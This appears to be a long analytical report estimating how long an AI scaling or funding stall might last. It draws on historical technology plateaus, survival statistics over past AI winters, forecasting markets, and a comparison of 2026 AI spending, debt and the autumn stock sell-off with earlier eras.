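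Airlines used engineering gains to improve fuel efficiency, range and capacity rather than speed. New airliners roughly doubled their fuel efficiency between 1960 and the late 2000s. According to *The Geography of Transport Systems*, range also improved, and an Airbus A380 can carry 50% more passenger traffic in a year than an early Boeing 747. Passengers evidently preferred cheaper tickets to shorter flights. Airlines now face pressure to fly even slower. Robson (2025), in *Why your flight could take longer in the future*, reports a Cambridge finding that flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5% to 7% but add about 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight.

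### Clock speed and other plateaus that misled people

The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take each second, rose for decades and then levelled off around 2005. Intel reached 3.8 billion steps a second, or 3.8 GHz, in late 2004 and abandoned its planned 4 GHz version of the same chip. It did not sell a processor that normally ran at 4 GHz until 2014.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. Each new generation of chips made transistors about 30% smaller in each direction, so twice as many fitted into the same area. The table shows the combined effect of the changes in one generation.

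| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat from the same area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Clock speeds could rise for so long without chips overheating because designers kept reducing the voltage. By the early 2000s, they could hardly reduce it further, because transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off. Continuing to raise clock speeds would then have doubled the heat with every generation.

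Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do many calculations at once. The graphics cards used to train the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest each had 512 arithmetic units running at about 1.5 GHz. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 16,896 running at up to about 2 GHz. Clock speed rose by less than a third in ten years, while the number of units rose 33-fold. Basic arithmetic operations per second rose about 42-fold, from 1.6 trillion to 67 trillion.

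Clock speeds plateaued just before the boom in neural networks, which parallel chips made possible. Clock speed alone was therefore a poor measure of progress in computing, but the plateau still mattered to many programmers. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, parallel units can make it at most ten times faster. Neural networks benefited from parallel chips because nearly all of their arithmetic can happen in parallel.

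Solar panel costs rose for a few years in the 2000s because materials were expensive. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) noted in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that industry experts expected the rise to be brief, and it was. The price of a panel was down to $0.82 per watt by 2013 and has fallen much further since. But experts in American nuclear power also expected a fall in costs that did not come, so an industry's confidence that its plateau is temporary is weak evidence.

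Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, are a good example of researchers getting past a supposed limit. They work only when very cold. The highest working temperature rose from 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 in 1973, then stalled for 13 years. Physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out anything above about 30. In 1986 a new family of ceramics reached that level, and by 1988 the record was about 125 (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The record at normal pressure passed 130 in 1993, then barely moved for the next three decades.

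### Are these cases hand-picked?

A list of stalled technologies compiled from memory can't be used to estimate how often technologies stall. Concorde and Apollo come to mind because they are famous, and they are famous partly because they stopped. Clock speed comes to mind because it makes the opposite point.

People can also get the answer they want by choosing the measure. Air travel looks stagnant by speed but healthy by cost or safety, and chips look stagnant by clock speed but vastly improved by total arithmetic. With enough measures to choose from, someone could find either a plateau or an advance in almost any technology. For AI, people should choose the measure before they know the result.

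Nagy and colleagues gathered every data series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, which gave them 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested several formulas by using data up to a past date to forecast the years that followed. Moore's law, in its general form, and Wright's law performed almost equally well. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles.

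Farmer and Lafond extended the test using Moore's law alone. In their model, the cost changes each year by a fixed average percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. When cost falls by about 10% a year, a typical shock is also about 10%. Over ten years, that trend would cut the cost to 37% of its starting level, a fall of 100 points on their logarithmic scale. Ten random shocks partly cancel out and typically add up to about 30 points. A decade without progress would require shocks totaling 100 points in the opposite direction, more than three times the typical amount.

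This calculation assumes that the underlying trend never changes, and a true plateau is such a change. The better evidence is that the forecasts worked. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 of them, up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes in cost. Some trends broke, but the breaks were "not so large and so common" as to make the method fail.

It is tempting to conclude that steady improvement almost never stops for decades. The data can't support that, for several reasons:

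- Most of Farmer and Lafond's series cover 25 years or fewer, so they could not contain a plateau as long as the Moon's.
- Many of the chemical series end in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972. That was just before oil prices jumped and made many chemicals dearer.
- Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. American nuclear power had the worst record of all. Most of the others were things like crude oil, corn and sugar, which had never been improving quickly, so 13 in 66 is not the rate at which progress stops either.
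- Both studies measure cost. Neither would have registered the end of supersonic flight or Moon landings, and they would have counted air travel as a success if its fares were falling.

Nagy and colleagues point out another gap, which matters more for a funding stall. Production rarely fell in their data, so they could not see what happens when it does. The two laws make different predictions for that case. Suppose yearly production has been doubling every three years and then levels off. Total production to date equals about 4.3 years of output at the new constant rate, so the next three doublings of the total take 4.3, 8.7 and 17 years. Under Wright's law, progress therefore slows sharply although nothing is wrong with the technology. Moore's law predicts no change. In later work by Lafond, Farmer and others, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two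 laws' forecast errors were still highly correlated, so that comparison does little to show which law is right when investment falls.

Grace's study for the research group AI Impacts covers performance as well as cost, and some of its series go back thousands of years. She and her colleagues examined 38 trends and found a fairly sharp change of pace in 15. They chose trends where they suspected sudden jumps, so the study cannot show how common plateaus are and probably overstates how often they end in a jump. But its examples show how long plateaus can last. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858 at about five times the weight of any earlier ship, apparently kept the size record for about 40 years. It never filled its holds, and shipowners had little reason to want a bigger ship.

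On this evidence, the cost of a product seems rarely to stop falling for several decades while people keep buying more of it. Halts that long are easier to find in a single measure of peak performance, such as speed or size, which buyers may stop caring about. No study here estimates how often such halts in performance occur, so estimates of how long an AI stall might last have to be made without that rate.

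### The cause a scaling stall would most resemble

A scaling stall would probably look most like the plateaus in airliner speed and clock speed. In both, physics allowed further progress but made each step harder than the last. The formula for language models that Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar quote follows the same pattern. Shortages of text and computing power would make each step harder still.

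The other causes fit less well. Regulation could stop companies from training larger models, but that would not be a scaling stall in the sense used here, because larger models might still have performed better. Lost skills would matter only later, if a slump lasted long enough for researchers to leave and chip factories to close. Lack of demand ended Apollo, but buyers seem unlikely to lose interest in more capable AI in the same way, though they might refuse to pay what it costs.

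The two closest cases, processor clock speed and airliner speed, ended very differently because buyers wanted different things. Computer users cared about computation rather than clock speed itself, and engineers had another way to supply more of it. Airlines wanted cheap seats more than speed, and nobody had a cheap way around the drag near the speed of sound. Like chip buyers, companies that buy AI want capable systems and don't care how developers make them. That gives developers a strong incentive to look for another route to capability, and inference-time compute may already be one.

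But an incentive to improve a technology doesn't create a way to do it. People wanted higher-temperature superconductors as much after 1993 as before 1986, and they still waited. The four long plateaus at the start of this comparison can't settle the matter, because funders mostly gave up in all of them, and none is a case of a whole industry spending heavily for decades on one goal without progress. They are evidence for a long pause if investors stop paying for better AI, but much weaker evidence about a stall during which funding continues.

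## Estimating how long a stall lasts from few cases

There is no general rate to go by, so an estimate of how long an AI stall might last has to start from past AI episodes. There are about six, which is enough to produce a number, but that number changes a lot with choices the evidence can't settle.

### One start rule and three end rules

A stall's length runs from when a funder decides to withdraw or a market peaks until large new funding arrives, the field regains its former size, or a system beats the previous best performance. Lengths are in years, calculated by subtracting calendar dates. A plus sign marks a censored case, one that hasn't ended yet.

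| Episode | Start | Until new large funding | Until field size regained | Until old best performance beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1966 | 25 | No count | 39 |
| Neural networks | 1969 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| British AI | 1973 | 10 | No count | No stall found |
| AI at large | 1986 | 26 | 26 | No stall found |
| Expert systems as a method | 1987 | 39+ | 39+ | No common test |
| Self-driving cars | 2021 | 5 | 5+ | No stall found |

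Several entries are judgement calls. The 39 years for machine translation run to the 2005 tests on general text, but counting only to the translation of weather bulletins would give 11. Nobody counted neural network researchers in 1969, so the 18 years run to 1987, when the field's main conference began, according to Communications of the ACM. The stall may have lasted longer, since a new conference doesn't prove that the field had regained its size. The entry for self-driving cars also relies on a proxy, investment outside the largest deals, which has stayed flat since 2022.

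The last column matters most for a scaling stall, and it is also the emptiest. In three of the six episodes, the best systems kept improving on at least some important tasks while the money was leaving. Only machine translation and neural networks have a capability stall with a known length. (British AI would join them if the test were general problem solving, where progress stopped for decades.)

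### The Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

Medical researchers often have to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of the study. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and so would treating the last check-up as the date of death. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both mistakes. Applied to stalls, it is

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every length, up to t, at which a stall ended.

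S(t) is the estimated chance that a stall lasts longer than t years. For each length, d is the number of stalls that ended at that length, and n is the number that had lasted at least that long. A censored case counts in n only up to the length for which it was observed.

Using the funding rule, the calculation has five steps.

| Length | Which stall ended | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
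| 5 years | Self-driving cars | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 10 years | British AI | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 17 years | Neural networks | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 25 years | Machine translation | 3 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 26 years | AI at large | 2 | 1/2 | 17% |

The estimated chance that a stall lasts more than 10 years is therefore 67%, and the chance that it lasts more than 20 years is 50%. The curve never reaches zero because the expert systems stall has still not ended after 39 years.

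Up to 20 years, the formula gives the same result as counting how many of the six stalls lasted longer. It matters more under the field-size rule, which has four usable cases: 5+, 18, 26 and 39+ years. Self-driving drops out after five years, before any other stall has ended, so n is 3 when the neural network stall ends at 18 years, and S falls to 67%. The chance of lasting beyond 10 years is then 100%, and beyond 20 years 67%. Wrongly treating the self-driving stall as finished at five years would give 75% and 50%.

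The 100% is obviously too high. It means only that no case in a tiny sample ended within ten years.

### How far the answer moves

The next table repeats the calculation with different choices. The first five rows use the funding rule.

| Cases | Number of cases | Beyond 10 years | Beyond 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six AI episodes | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Machine translation counted from 1975, when the last US project closed | 6 | 67% | 33% |
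| Neural networks counted from 1965, when a leading group gave up | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| Expert systems treated as part of AI at large | 5 | 60% | 40% |
| Speech recognition added, 8 years from 1976 | 7 | 57% | 43% |
| Field-size rule | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| Performance rule, the two known stalls | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Performance rule, "no stall found" counted as zero years | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| The six AI episodes and four plateaus outside AI | 10 | 80% | 70% |
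| The same ten, with clock speed and superconductors | 12 | 75% | 58% |

Moving one start date by a few years, from one defensible date to another, can shift the 20-year figure by 17 percentage points, because each of the six cases counts for a sixth of it.

The first of the two performance rows shows how long a capability stall lasts once it has begun, which is the relevant estimate for anyone worried about a scaling stall. It is based on two cases. The second row shows how long the best system takes to improve after a funding collapse. Its estimate is much more reassuring, and it applies to the concern that investors will panic while models are still improving.

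The four plateaus outside AI are supersonic passenger flight, crewed Moon landings, American nuclear power and airliner cruising speed. Each lasted more than 30 years, whether its end is marked by the return of money or of performance, so their exact lengths don't affect either figure. Adding them raises the chance of a stall lasting more than 20 years from 50% to 70%. Also including processor clock speed (ten years) and superconductors (13 years) lowers it to 58%, though funders never left either field, so these cases don't strictly meet the start rule. Adding the superconductor plateau that began in 1993 would raise it to 62%.

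A forecaster could keep listing plateaus indefinitely. Because people list them from memory, the average length mostly reflects how many long and short ones they thought of.

### Six cases that are fewer than six

If the six AI episodes were independent draws from one population, a 95% confidence interval for the share of stalls lasting 20 years would run from 12% to 88%. Six cases can therefore rule out only the claims that AI stalls almost always or almost never last that long.

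The episodes aren't independent, so even this interval is too narrow. The table counts the collapse of expert systems twice, once on its own and once as a large part of the wider AI slump. The British cut fell in the middle of the neural network gap. The table leaves out a second lean period for neural networks, from the mid-1990s to 2012, because the ImageNet result that ended it also helped end the wider AI slump. Counted strictly, there might be three or four separate episodes.

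The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that censored cases are like the others except that they haven't finished yet. That is reasonable for self-driving companies, which may regain investors next year, but doubtful for expert systems, because a method may never come back once a better one has replaced it.

### Davidson's priors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from so little evidence concerns when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, rather than how long a stall lasts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how soon someone should expect AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

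He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After N failures, the rule puts the chance of another failure at (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 64 failures, the chance of 16 more is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. The rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year. He replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability" based on comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the chance of 16 more failures becomes 363/379, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. He also counts trials by researchers' time and computing power, and gives some weight to AGI being impossible.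 His central estimate is then 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignores how capable current systems are, so these figures are a starting point from 2021 rather than a current forecast.

The same arithmetic can also estimate how long a stall lasts, although Davidson doesn't use it this way. The six AI stalls add up to 122 years under the funding rule, and five of them ended, which is about one ending per 24 years of stall. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 24, the chance that a stall lasts more than 10 years is 23/33, or 70%, and the chance that it lasts more than 20 years is 23/43, or 53%. These figures are close to the Kaplan–Meier ones because both come from the same six cases, so the agreement is not independent support.

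One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, calls the method "useless" because there is no clear first trial and nobody could choose a sensible probability for one. The objection is strong for AGI, because nobody has seen AGI happen and Davidson says this choice affects his result more than any other. It is weaker for stalls, because some have ended and their lengths can constrain the choice.

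His 4% comes from counting calendar years as trials. It becomes 8% if he counts growth in researchers' total working time, and 15% if he counts growth in computing power. Stalls may also end after a certain amount of research rather than a certain number of years. That would affect every figure in the duration table, because calendar lengths from decades when the field was tiny would overstate the wait in a much larger one.

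### A question asked in a boom

Most people who ask how long AI winters last ask while AI is popular. Someone asking at the end of 1975 would have had three cases (machine translation, neural networks and British AI), all ongoing, and no evidence that AI stalls ever end. By the end of 2000, three stalls had ended and two were ongoing, and the funding rule would have given an 80% chance of a stall lasting 10 years and a 40% chance of it lasting 20.

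The 20-year figure is higher today than it would have been in 2000, because the two stalls then open both ran past 20 years. The current boom therefore hasn't made this calculation more optimistic. The choice of cases is more likely to have distorted it. The list consists mainly of ideas whose descendants are now thriving, since histories of AI follow those. It omits artificial life, as well as cybernetics, which according to Communications of the ACM fizzled in the same way decades earlier. Adding both as censored cases of more than 20 years would raise the six-case estimate to 75% for 10 years and 63% for 20.

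In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader makes a similar argument about AGI. More people take an interest in its timing as it approaches, so a randomly chosen one should expect to be living near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling of the end. The commenter concludes that AGI is probably closer than Davidson's method implies. But a boom that leads nowhere would also attract many people, so their number alone can't show whether a boom will end in AGI or a slump.

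This boom may already have peaked. Richter (2026), in *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*, reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 6 October 2026. By 20 November the index had fallen 18.4% and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 47%. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting? (2026)*, a column published on 1 December, reports a 45% fall in a leading index of chip companies but notes that Nvidia's revenue was still growing strongly.

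Under the market-peak rule, a seventh case may have begun on 6 October. It would be censored at about eight weeks, before the first ending at five years, so it would leave every estimate unchanged. The rule is also easy to apply too early. The Nasdaq fell to 20,690 in late March 2026, below its low in the autumn sell-off up to 20 November, and then rose to a new high.

### Forecasts that an AI bubble will burst

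Forecasting sites ask when a slump will start, and hardly ever how long it will last. Their latest available figures mostly predate the sell-off.

On 10 October, four days after the peak, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting in 2026 at 6% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). In April, traders on another site, Manifold, had put the chance of it bursting before 2028 at 39% (*Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*). The two figures are compatible, since Manifold's question covered about 20 months and Polymarket's covered less than three.

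Manifold's question resolves as "yes" if at least three major news outlets describe a sustained downturn as an AI crash or burst bubble. A downturn can qualify if at least three leading AI companies lose 30% of their value for three months in a row. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and TSMC were all down by at least 35% on 20 November, by Richter's figures. If they stay there into the new year and the press blames AI, the event given a 39% chance will have happened, even if every AI laboratory keeps its budget.

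Individual forecasters disagree more sharply. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* gives a 70% chance of a large fall in AI investment, with a crash in AI shares, by August 2029, partly on the grounds that OpenAI would probably fail to make something special out of its existing models. Capability has since risen faster than before, which removes that reason, but a crash is still possible. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus and Remmelt both expect AI to improve gradually. Marcus expects users to keep paying for products that already suit them. Remmelt expects a crash by 2029, because companies are spending too much on data centres to run products that are becoming interchangeable. Better test scores would not settle their disagreement, which is about profits.

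The Metaculus question closest to a capability stall is *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* In January 2025, its 195 forecasters gave 29.5% to "AI-Fizzle", the world in which AI progress stalls and disappoints, but that outcome has no specified duration. An older Metaculus question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), asked for the index's value at the end of 2021. Forecasters predicted −0.632 and the result was −0.5, but these are index points, not probabilities of a winter. The same page lists a forecast by 74 people that yearly investment in AI companies will roughly triple between 2025 and 2032, to $1.94 trillion, which leaves little room for a long funding stall.

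Warnings in the press are a poor substitute for such forecasts. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* describes a study by academics at Cambridge and London Business School, who used language models to analyse 795,964 articles published in the Economist over 170 years. On average the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses actually occurred about 5.7% of the time. Still, the study found that unusually intense warnings tend to precede lower returns on the Nasdaq over the next one to two years. It put the probability of a bubble in US shares at the end of September 2026 at up to 97%.

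Multiplying one of these forecasts by a survival estimate overstates the chance of a long stall. Manifold's 39% times the 50% from the six AI episodes gives about a 20% chance of a burst before 2028 that leads to a stall of more than 20 years. But a three-month fall in three share prices can count as a burst in Manifold's question, while the duration table includes only collapses deep enough for historians or journalists to remember. Most bad quarters for technology shares never become a winter, and nobody has estimated how much this inflates the product.

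## How today's AI funding differs from that of the 1970s and 1980s

Who funds AI partly determines whether a fall in share prices becomes a long funding stall. In the 1970s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, and a single official could end a programme. By 1985 companies were also spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. In 2026 four American companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, most of it on data centres and chips, using money from their customers, lenders and shareholders.

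### Who paid, how much and why

The table adjusts the old sums for inflation using rough multiples. US consumer prices are now about ten times their mid-1960s level, seven times their early-1970s level, nearly four times their 1981 level and three times their 1985 level.

| Who paid | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, machine translation, about 1956–1965 | $2 million a year | $20 million a year | To read Russian documents |
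| DARPA, speech recognition, 1971–1976 | $3 million a year | $20 million a year | To get computers to understand connected speech |
| Japan's government, Fifth Generation project, from 1981 | $850 million over about a decade | $3 billion in all | To build a new kind of computer |
| DARPA, Strategic Computing, 1983–1985 | $100 million | $300 million | To obtain military applications |
| Companies worldwide, 1985 | Over $1 billion a year | Over $3 billion a year | To cut costs and depend less on scarce specialists |
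| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | The same | To sell computing and AI services, and to keep up with each other |

The four companies raised their 2026 capital spending plans during the year. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the forecasts after the third quarter as $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion.

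The last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others because it covers capital spending (buildings and equipment), some of which has nothing to do with AI. The billion dollars of 1985 went mostly to in-house departments. But even if only half of the $740 billion were for AI, that would still be more than 100 times the 1985 figure after inflation. Spending has grown by a similar factor as a share of American output, from about 0.02% in 1985 to 2.44% for the four companies' capital spending, according to Huxiu.

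If the four companies had halved their planned $725 billion, they would have spent about $363 billion, 12% less than in 2025 and roughly 120 times what companies spent on AI in 1985. Spending of $740 billion would have to halve eight times to fall to the 1985 level.

Halving this spending would still severely hurt suppliers. Chipmakers would lose about half their orders from these customers, and companies that had borrowed expecting growth might not be able to repay. The old cuts were similar in proportion. US Air Force support for machine translation, for example, fell by 65% in a year. The harm depends largely on the size of the cut, but how much work can continue depends on how much funding is left.

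The reasons for spending have changed too. DARPA wanted military results and could stop paying when it didn't get them. Today's companies think they would lose their position if they stopped. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) explains that they treat computing capacity as the main source of AI capability and competitive advantage, so they keep buying it while their shares fall.

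They also have paying customers on a scale the expert systems companies never had. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. AI tools have millions of users, whereas the Lisp machine industry had sold perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a survey of 180 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut, though the survey ran from May to July, before shares fell.

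OpenAI's revenue is less certain. In September, Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion a year. According to International Business Times' *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech*, the Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion in early December, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Both figures can't be right unless they measure different things. Even the lower one is about 17 times what all companies spent on AI in 1985, adjusted for inflation.

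### Hendler's conditions for an AI winter

In 2008 the computer scientist James Hendler attributed the AI winter of the 1980s to a combination of falling government funding, a loss of recognition for AI's successes, and a rapid drop in the cost of the hardware that AI needed (summarised in Wilson 2025, *NLP Meets the World*).

Hendler argued that the American government's cuts to AI funding in the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect, because projects that already had funding ran to completion. The dates don't fit this well, since the cuts came around 1973 to 1975 and the damage should have appeared between about 1978 and 1985, when companies were starting AI groups and DARPA was launching Strategic Computing. DARPA's cuts after 1987 match the collapse better. Today a cut in public grants would remove only a small part of the money behind large models, although it could leave the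 field short of trained researchers years later. A closer equivalent would be a pullback by the four big companies, and none has pulled back so far.

Hendler says AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were working in industry and moved on to problems where they had made less progress. Wilson sees a similar pattern in spam filters and searchable scans of old books, which few people now credit to language research. Language models, by contrast, are sold as AI, and companies now apply that label to as much as they can. Some researchers deny that the models can think, but that is unlikely to stop customers who find them useful from paying for them.

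Lisp machine makers failed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become good enough. Computing is getting cheaper now too, and some of the largest buyers of AI chips are designing their own. But analysts quoted by The Straits Times say demand still exceeds supply because buyers spend the savings on more computing. An AI group in 1987 needed only enough computing to run its programs, so cheaper machines reduced its spending. Companies that train language models expect better results from every increase in computing. If scaling stalled, they would no longer expect this, and falling hardware costs could shrink the market as they did in 1987.

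None of Hendler's three conditions is clearly present in late 2026, though Wilson warns that judging them is partly subjective. The list is also incomplete because it leaves out the expensive upkeep of expert systems and the targets that DARPA's vehicle missed. A field could therefore avoid all three conditions and still lose its funding.

### Debt, circular deals and weak returns

The best reasons to expect a funding stall today have little to do with the 1970s or 1980s. One is that three of the four companies discussed here have begun to spend more than their operations bring in. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, by Finance.ua's figures, the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4 billion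 to minus $45.2 billion. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

Big cloud companies now fund part of their AI spending with debt. The Business Times' opinion piece *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) puts their bond sales at about $17 billion in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Debt makes a slowdown more dangerous because interest and lease payments are fixed. A company that borrowed on the assumption that spending would keep accelerating can get into trouble if spending merely levels off. In the 1970s and 1980s, DARPA could cut its AI budget without defaulting on any debt.

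Suppliers also finance some of the demand for their own products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the pair has bought anything. Some real deals are similar, though less neat. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and has guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for a data centre campus that will house Nvidia chips for OpenAI. It also holds a stake in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, and has agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Such arrangements make demand hard to measure, though they don't prove that it is fake. An investor writing in NDTV Profit (2026) predicts that they will unwind in 2027.

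AI funding is as concentrated as it was in the 1970s, when DARPA dominated it. Amazon accounts for 30% of the four companies' plans. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *高負債、高槓桿、高周轉* (2026), estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the roughly $2 trillion in orders held by five cloud companies, and neither customer was profitable. Unlike in the 1970s, the large funders compete, so a cut by one gives the others a reason to continue. But they depend on the same lenders and react to the same interest rates, and a shock that hit all of them at once would leave no funder the size of DARPA to take over.

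According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found that AI's economic effect doesn't yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns. Microsoft and Amazon, the only big cloud companies that disclose AI revenue, report $60 billion to $70 billion a year between them, while their combined capital spending in 2026 is around $400 billion. The Business Times puts an AI chip's useful life at two to five years. If all of the $400 billion had to pay for itself in four years, it would need to bring in $100 billion a year before electricity and wages. The amount actually needed is lower, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the money isn't for AI, but next year's spending will add to it.

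Studies of particular tasks are more encouraging. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, cites studies in which AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14% to 15%, that of software developers by 26%, and marketing output by 50%. These gains are compatible with the panel's finding. If customer support makes up a tenth of a company's costs and its staff handle 15% more cases per hour, the company can save about 1.3% of its costs, and only if it employs fewer people or has more customers to serve. A saving that small is hard to detect in a year's accounts. The gains may grow, since most companies are still working out how to use the tools.

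### The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

Several of these worries came to a head in the autumn. The table gives the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq index peaks |
| 29 October | Alphabet falls about 12% after its results, its worst day since it listed in 2004 |
| 30 October | Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lose more than $1 trillion in value |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia's chief executive |
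| 19 November | Anthropic lists its shares at $83 and raises $81.3 billion |
| 20 November | Nvidia reaches $124.50, 49% below its high |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang, and its shares gain nearly $1 trillion in value |
| 25 November | The Nasdaq 100 is briefly 20% below its recent high, and Anthropic drops below $75 |
| 4 December | Nvidia falls 7.8% and the Nasdaq 2.4% |

The October events come from Quiroz-Gutierrez and from an AFP report, TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. Nvidia's prices come from International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, and the events of 25 November from The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). The latest figures come from a Reuters report, The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).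 It reported that on 4 December an index of chip companies was still up 32% for the year and the S&P 500 was up almost 7%. The autumn sell-off had erased only part of the year's gains, even for chipmakers.

Investors had several reasons to sell. They doubted that the spending would pay off, and US interest rates were rising, which makes borrowing more expensive. Huang left and came back amid a scandal over an affair, the government announced new tariffs, and the Democrats won the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of tougher rules on data centres. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG told The Irish Times that higher interest rates were the real problem. No analyst in these reports blamed a lack of progress in the models, so the sell-off is weak evidence that AI capabilities have stalled.

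It has hardly touched spending plans so far. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled in late October that they would keep spending. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, about 3%, but its finance chief attributed this to construction delays at its partners, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Dell raised its forecasts in November for the third time this year, which suggests customers were still ordering servers, but its shares fell 7.2%. On 12 November, The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast* reported that Morgan Stanley had moved a fifth of the data centre capacity it expected in 2028 to 2029 but had not changed its spending forecast. Banks earn fees on this kind of investment, so Morgan Stanley has a financial interest in the forecast.

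However, the big companies announced these plans in October, before the worst of the fall, and most won't report again until early 2027. In Bank of America's November survey, reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

New funding has become much harder to get for weaker borrowers. *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 25 November) gives a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031. A company that borrows $100 million for chips and repays it in equal instalments over four years pays about $29 million a year at 6% interest and $37 million at 18%, so it needs considerably more revenue from its customers to break even. The cost of insuring against a default also reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. The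 Australian data centre company Firmus had already pulled back from a planned listing in October, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

The strongest companies could still raise money. Anthropic completed its listing one day before Nvidia's low, and in early December Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. But anyone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 had lost about a tenth of their money within a week, which may discourage people from buying into the next listing.

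### The 914-company dataset

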